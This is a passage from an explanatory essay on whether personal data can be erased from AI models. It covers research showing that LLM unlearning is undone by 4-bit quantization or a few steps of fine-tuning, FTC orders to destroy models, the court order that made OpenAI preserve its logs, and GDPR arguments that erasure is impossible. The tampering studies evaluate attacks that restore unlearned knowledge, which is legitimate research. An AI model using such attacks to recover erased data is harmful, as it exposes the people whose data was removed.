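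Unlearned information sometimes returns without any new training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models whose weights had been rounded so that they needed fewer computing resources to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general performance, the models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. These methods change the weights very little, so rounding can undo the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.53, rounding can turn both numbers into 0.5.

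*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearning methods under 11 kinds of attack, some using only prompts and others altering the model itself. The researchers could reverse the unlearning done by leading methods within 16 steps of further training, a tiny fraction of the training needed to build a model.

These experiments mostly concerned books, news, general facts and hazardous knowledge, which usually appear many times in training data. Mr Hale's diagnosis might appear only once or twice, and so leave less to recover. Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more successful on facts learned in a late round of fine-tuning, which is closer to training on prompts. Users of a hosted chatbot also can't normally retrain or round its weights. The results are most worrying for models that anyone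 can download, and for providers that want to tell a regulator they have erased the data.

A provider can't easily prove that unlearning worked either. Staufer notes that related facts overlap inside a model, which makes it hard to confirm that one of them is gone, and that some common privacy attacks perform barely better than chance. A test that finds nothing after unlearning is therefore useful only if the same test could detect the diagnosis in the original model.

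### American orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes avoided these difficulties by requiring a company to destroy the whole model. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces this remedy to the case of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. The remedy became better known in 2021 through a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever.

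According to the FTC, Everalbum had promised to use facial recognition only if users switched it on, but activated it automatically for most of them. It also kept the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those files and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. Washington Legal Foundation (2021) quotes the order as covering models developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app, so the FTC didn't have to show that anyone could extract a face from the models.

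The table compares Everalbum with later cases.

| Case | What the company had to delete or stop |
| --- | --- |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos and videos from closed accounts; models built from users' uploads |
| WW International and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data collected without proper parental consent; algorithms derived from the data |
| Amazon Alexa, 2023 | Inactive child accounts and certain recordings and location data; use of data for product development after a deletion request |
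| Rite Aid, 2023 | Facial-recognition images; algorithms and other products developed from them |
| OkCupid and Match, 2026 | Misleading statements about privacy; no deletion |

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app called Kurbo for children as young as eight. The FTC obtained a $1.5 million penalty and an order that required the company to destroy any models trained on the children's data. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that nobody had accused Kurbo of training an algorithm on the data, so there may have been no model to destroy. In a separate case, the FTC also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them.

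The Alexa case is closer to that of a chatbot provider that offers users a deletion button. Amazon told users that they could delete their voice recordings at any time. According to the FTC, Amazon deleted files in some places but kept written transcripts elsewhere, in a form it could use to develop products. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon said it kept children's recordings to respond to commands, to let parents review them and to improve speech recognition. The FTC argued that the recordings were especially valuable for training because children speak differently from adults.

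Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The order also banned it from using location and voice data to create or improve any "data product" once a user had asked it to delete that data. The terms the FTC announced did not require Amazon to destroy its existing speech models. An order like this would help Mr Hale less than one like Everalbum's, because it would stop new training on deleted data but leave the old model in use.

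These orders came from settlements, so no court had to decide whether the models contained personal data. They are better evidence against premise 5, that legal duties apply only to what a provider keeps, than against premise 3. An order covering everything a company built from users' data could apply to a model even if the model retained nothing about any particular user.

Destroying a whole model is also an imprecise remedy. If one unlawfully used prompt were enough, an order worded like Everalbum's could require a provider to destroy a chatbot that had learned from millions of lawfully used documents. Such an order would better suit an adapter trained only on a clinic's letters.

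The FTC has recently become less willing to seek such orders. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match over nearly three million users' photos, which OkCupid had given to the AI company Clarifai. The settlement prohibited the two companies from misrepresenting their privacy practices but required no payment or deletion, and a $10 million settlement with Disney required no deletion either (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms is among "the more extreme measures", although "all options are definitely on the table".

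Clarifai deleted the OKCupid user photos and the facial-recognition models it had trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It deleted them more than a decade after receiving the photos. The company didn't tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

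Other recent orders also suggest that the FTC is retreating from restricting how companies use data. In Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, two former FTC officials and a former general counsel of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau criticise a May 2026 settlement with the data broker Kochava because it restricts the sale of sensitive location data but doesn't ban Kochava's own use of the data. The FTC does still order companies to delete data. In June 2026 it told an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach affecting 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026). The FTC hasn't renounced ordering companies to destroy models, but users can't count on it to seek that remedy now.

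### An order to keep every log

Courts can also order a company to keep data. On 13 May 2025, in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a federal judge ordered the company to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*).

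OpenAI could sort the affected logs by account. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the preservation order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most API customers, but not Enterprise and Edu accounts or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI put the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and said it could use them only to meet legal obligations. Its duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. In October it was still keeping some data from April to September, but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

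A provider can't sort a model's weights this way. A court could order it to save a copy of the model, which is only a large file, and the copy might be valuable evidence. But the provider couldn't set aside what the model learned from Plus accounts or remove what it learned from users in Europe. If it updated the model every few hours, as Cursor does, it would also have to save several versions a day to show when a particular prompt had an effect.

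OpenAI said the preservation order didn't affect customers with zero data retention because it never stored their prompts and answers. This was sensible, since OpenAI doesn't train on business data by default. But the exemption shows another gap, because a provider that trained on each prompt immediately and then discarded the text would also have had no log to preserve, even though the prompts had changed its model.

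### The impossibility objection

Critics of applying the GDPR to model weights argue that it would create duties nobody can perform, which legislators probably didn't intend. A provider can't list everything a model contains about a particular person, can't reliably correct one fact, and may be unable to prove that it has erased one. The GDPR's text gives the argument some support. The duty to inform people has an exception for impossibility or disproportionate effort, but the basic duty to erase in Article 17 does not. Applied literally, Article 17 could require a company to rebuild a model for one person.

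Nolte and colleagues accept that these rights are hard to implement and may strain the GDPR's aim of applying to every technology in the same way. But they argue that practical difficulty doesn't decide whether the law applies. Information is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, however hard it is to delete. Otherwise, a company could escape the law by storing data in a form that made deletion difficult.

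The EDPB's taskforce took a similar position in its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* quotes the taskforce's statement that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". This is less harsh than it sounds, because Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start. Before training, a provider can remove patients' names, leave out medical notes or keep each customer's data in a separate adapter. A provider that does none of these things is partly responsible if it later cannot comply.

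Retraining is possible, so cost is a better objection than impossibility. Staufer reports that Google receives an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove links from its search results. If an AI provider received as many and each retraining used $5 million of energy, retraining separately for every request would cost $235 billion a month. Retraining once a month to cover all the requests would cost about $106 per request. Energy is only part of the cost of training, and monthly retraining may be unrealistic for the largest models, but the cost would still depend heavily on whether regulators let providers combine requests.

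The objection is also weaker in the cases that matter most to Mr Hale. If a chatbot names his illness whenever someone asks, the provider can find the problem with a single question, block the answer the same day and check after the next training run whether the model still names the illness. Erasure is hardest when the diagnosis has left only a faint trace that no test can find, but the provider may then be able to show that the chance of extraction is insignificant, in which case the GDPR gives Mr Hale no right over the weights. The difficult cases are those in between, where an expert can sometimes recover the diagnosis but the provider can't reliably remove it. For those, the CNIL's combination of filters now and retraining later is a workable compromise, though the diagnosis stays in the model until it is retrained.
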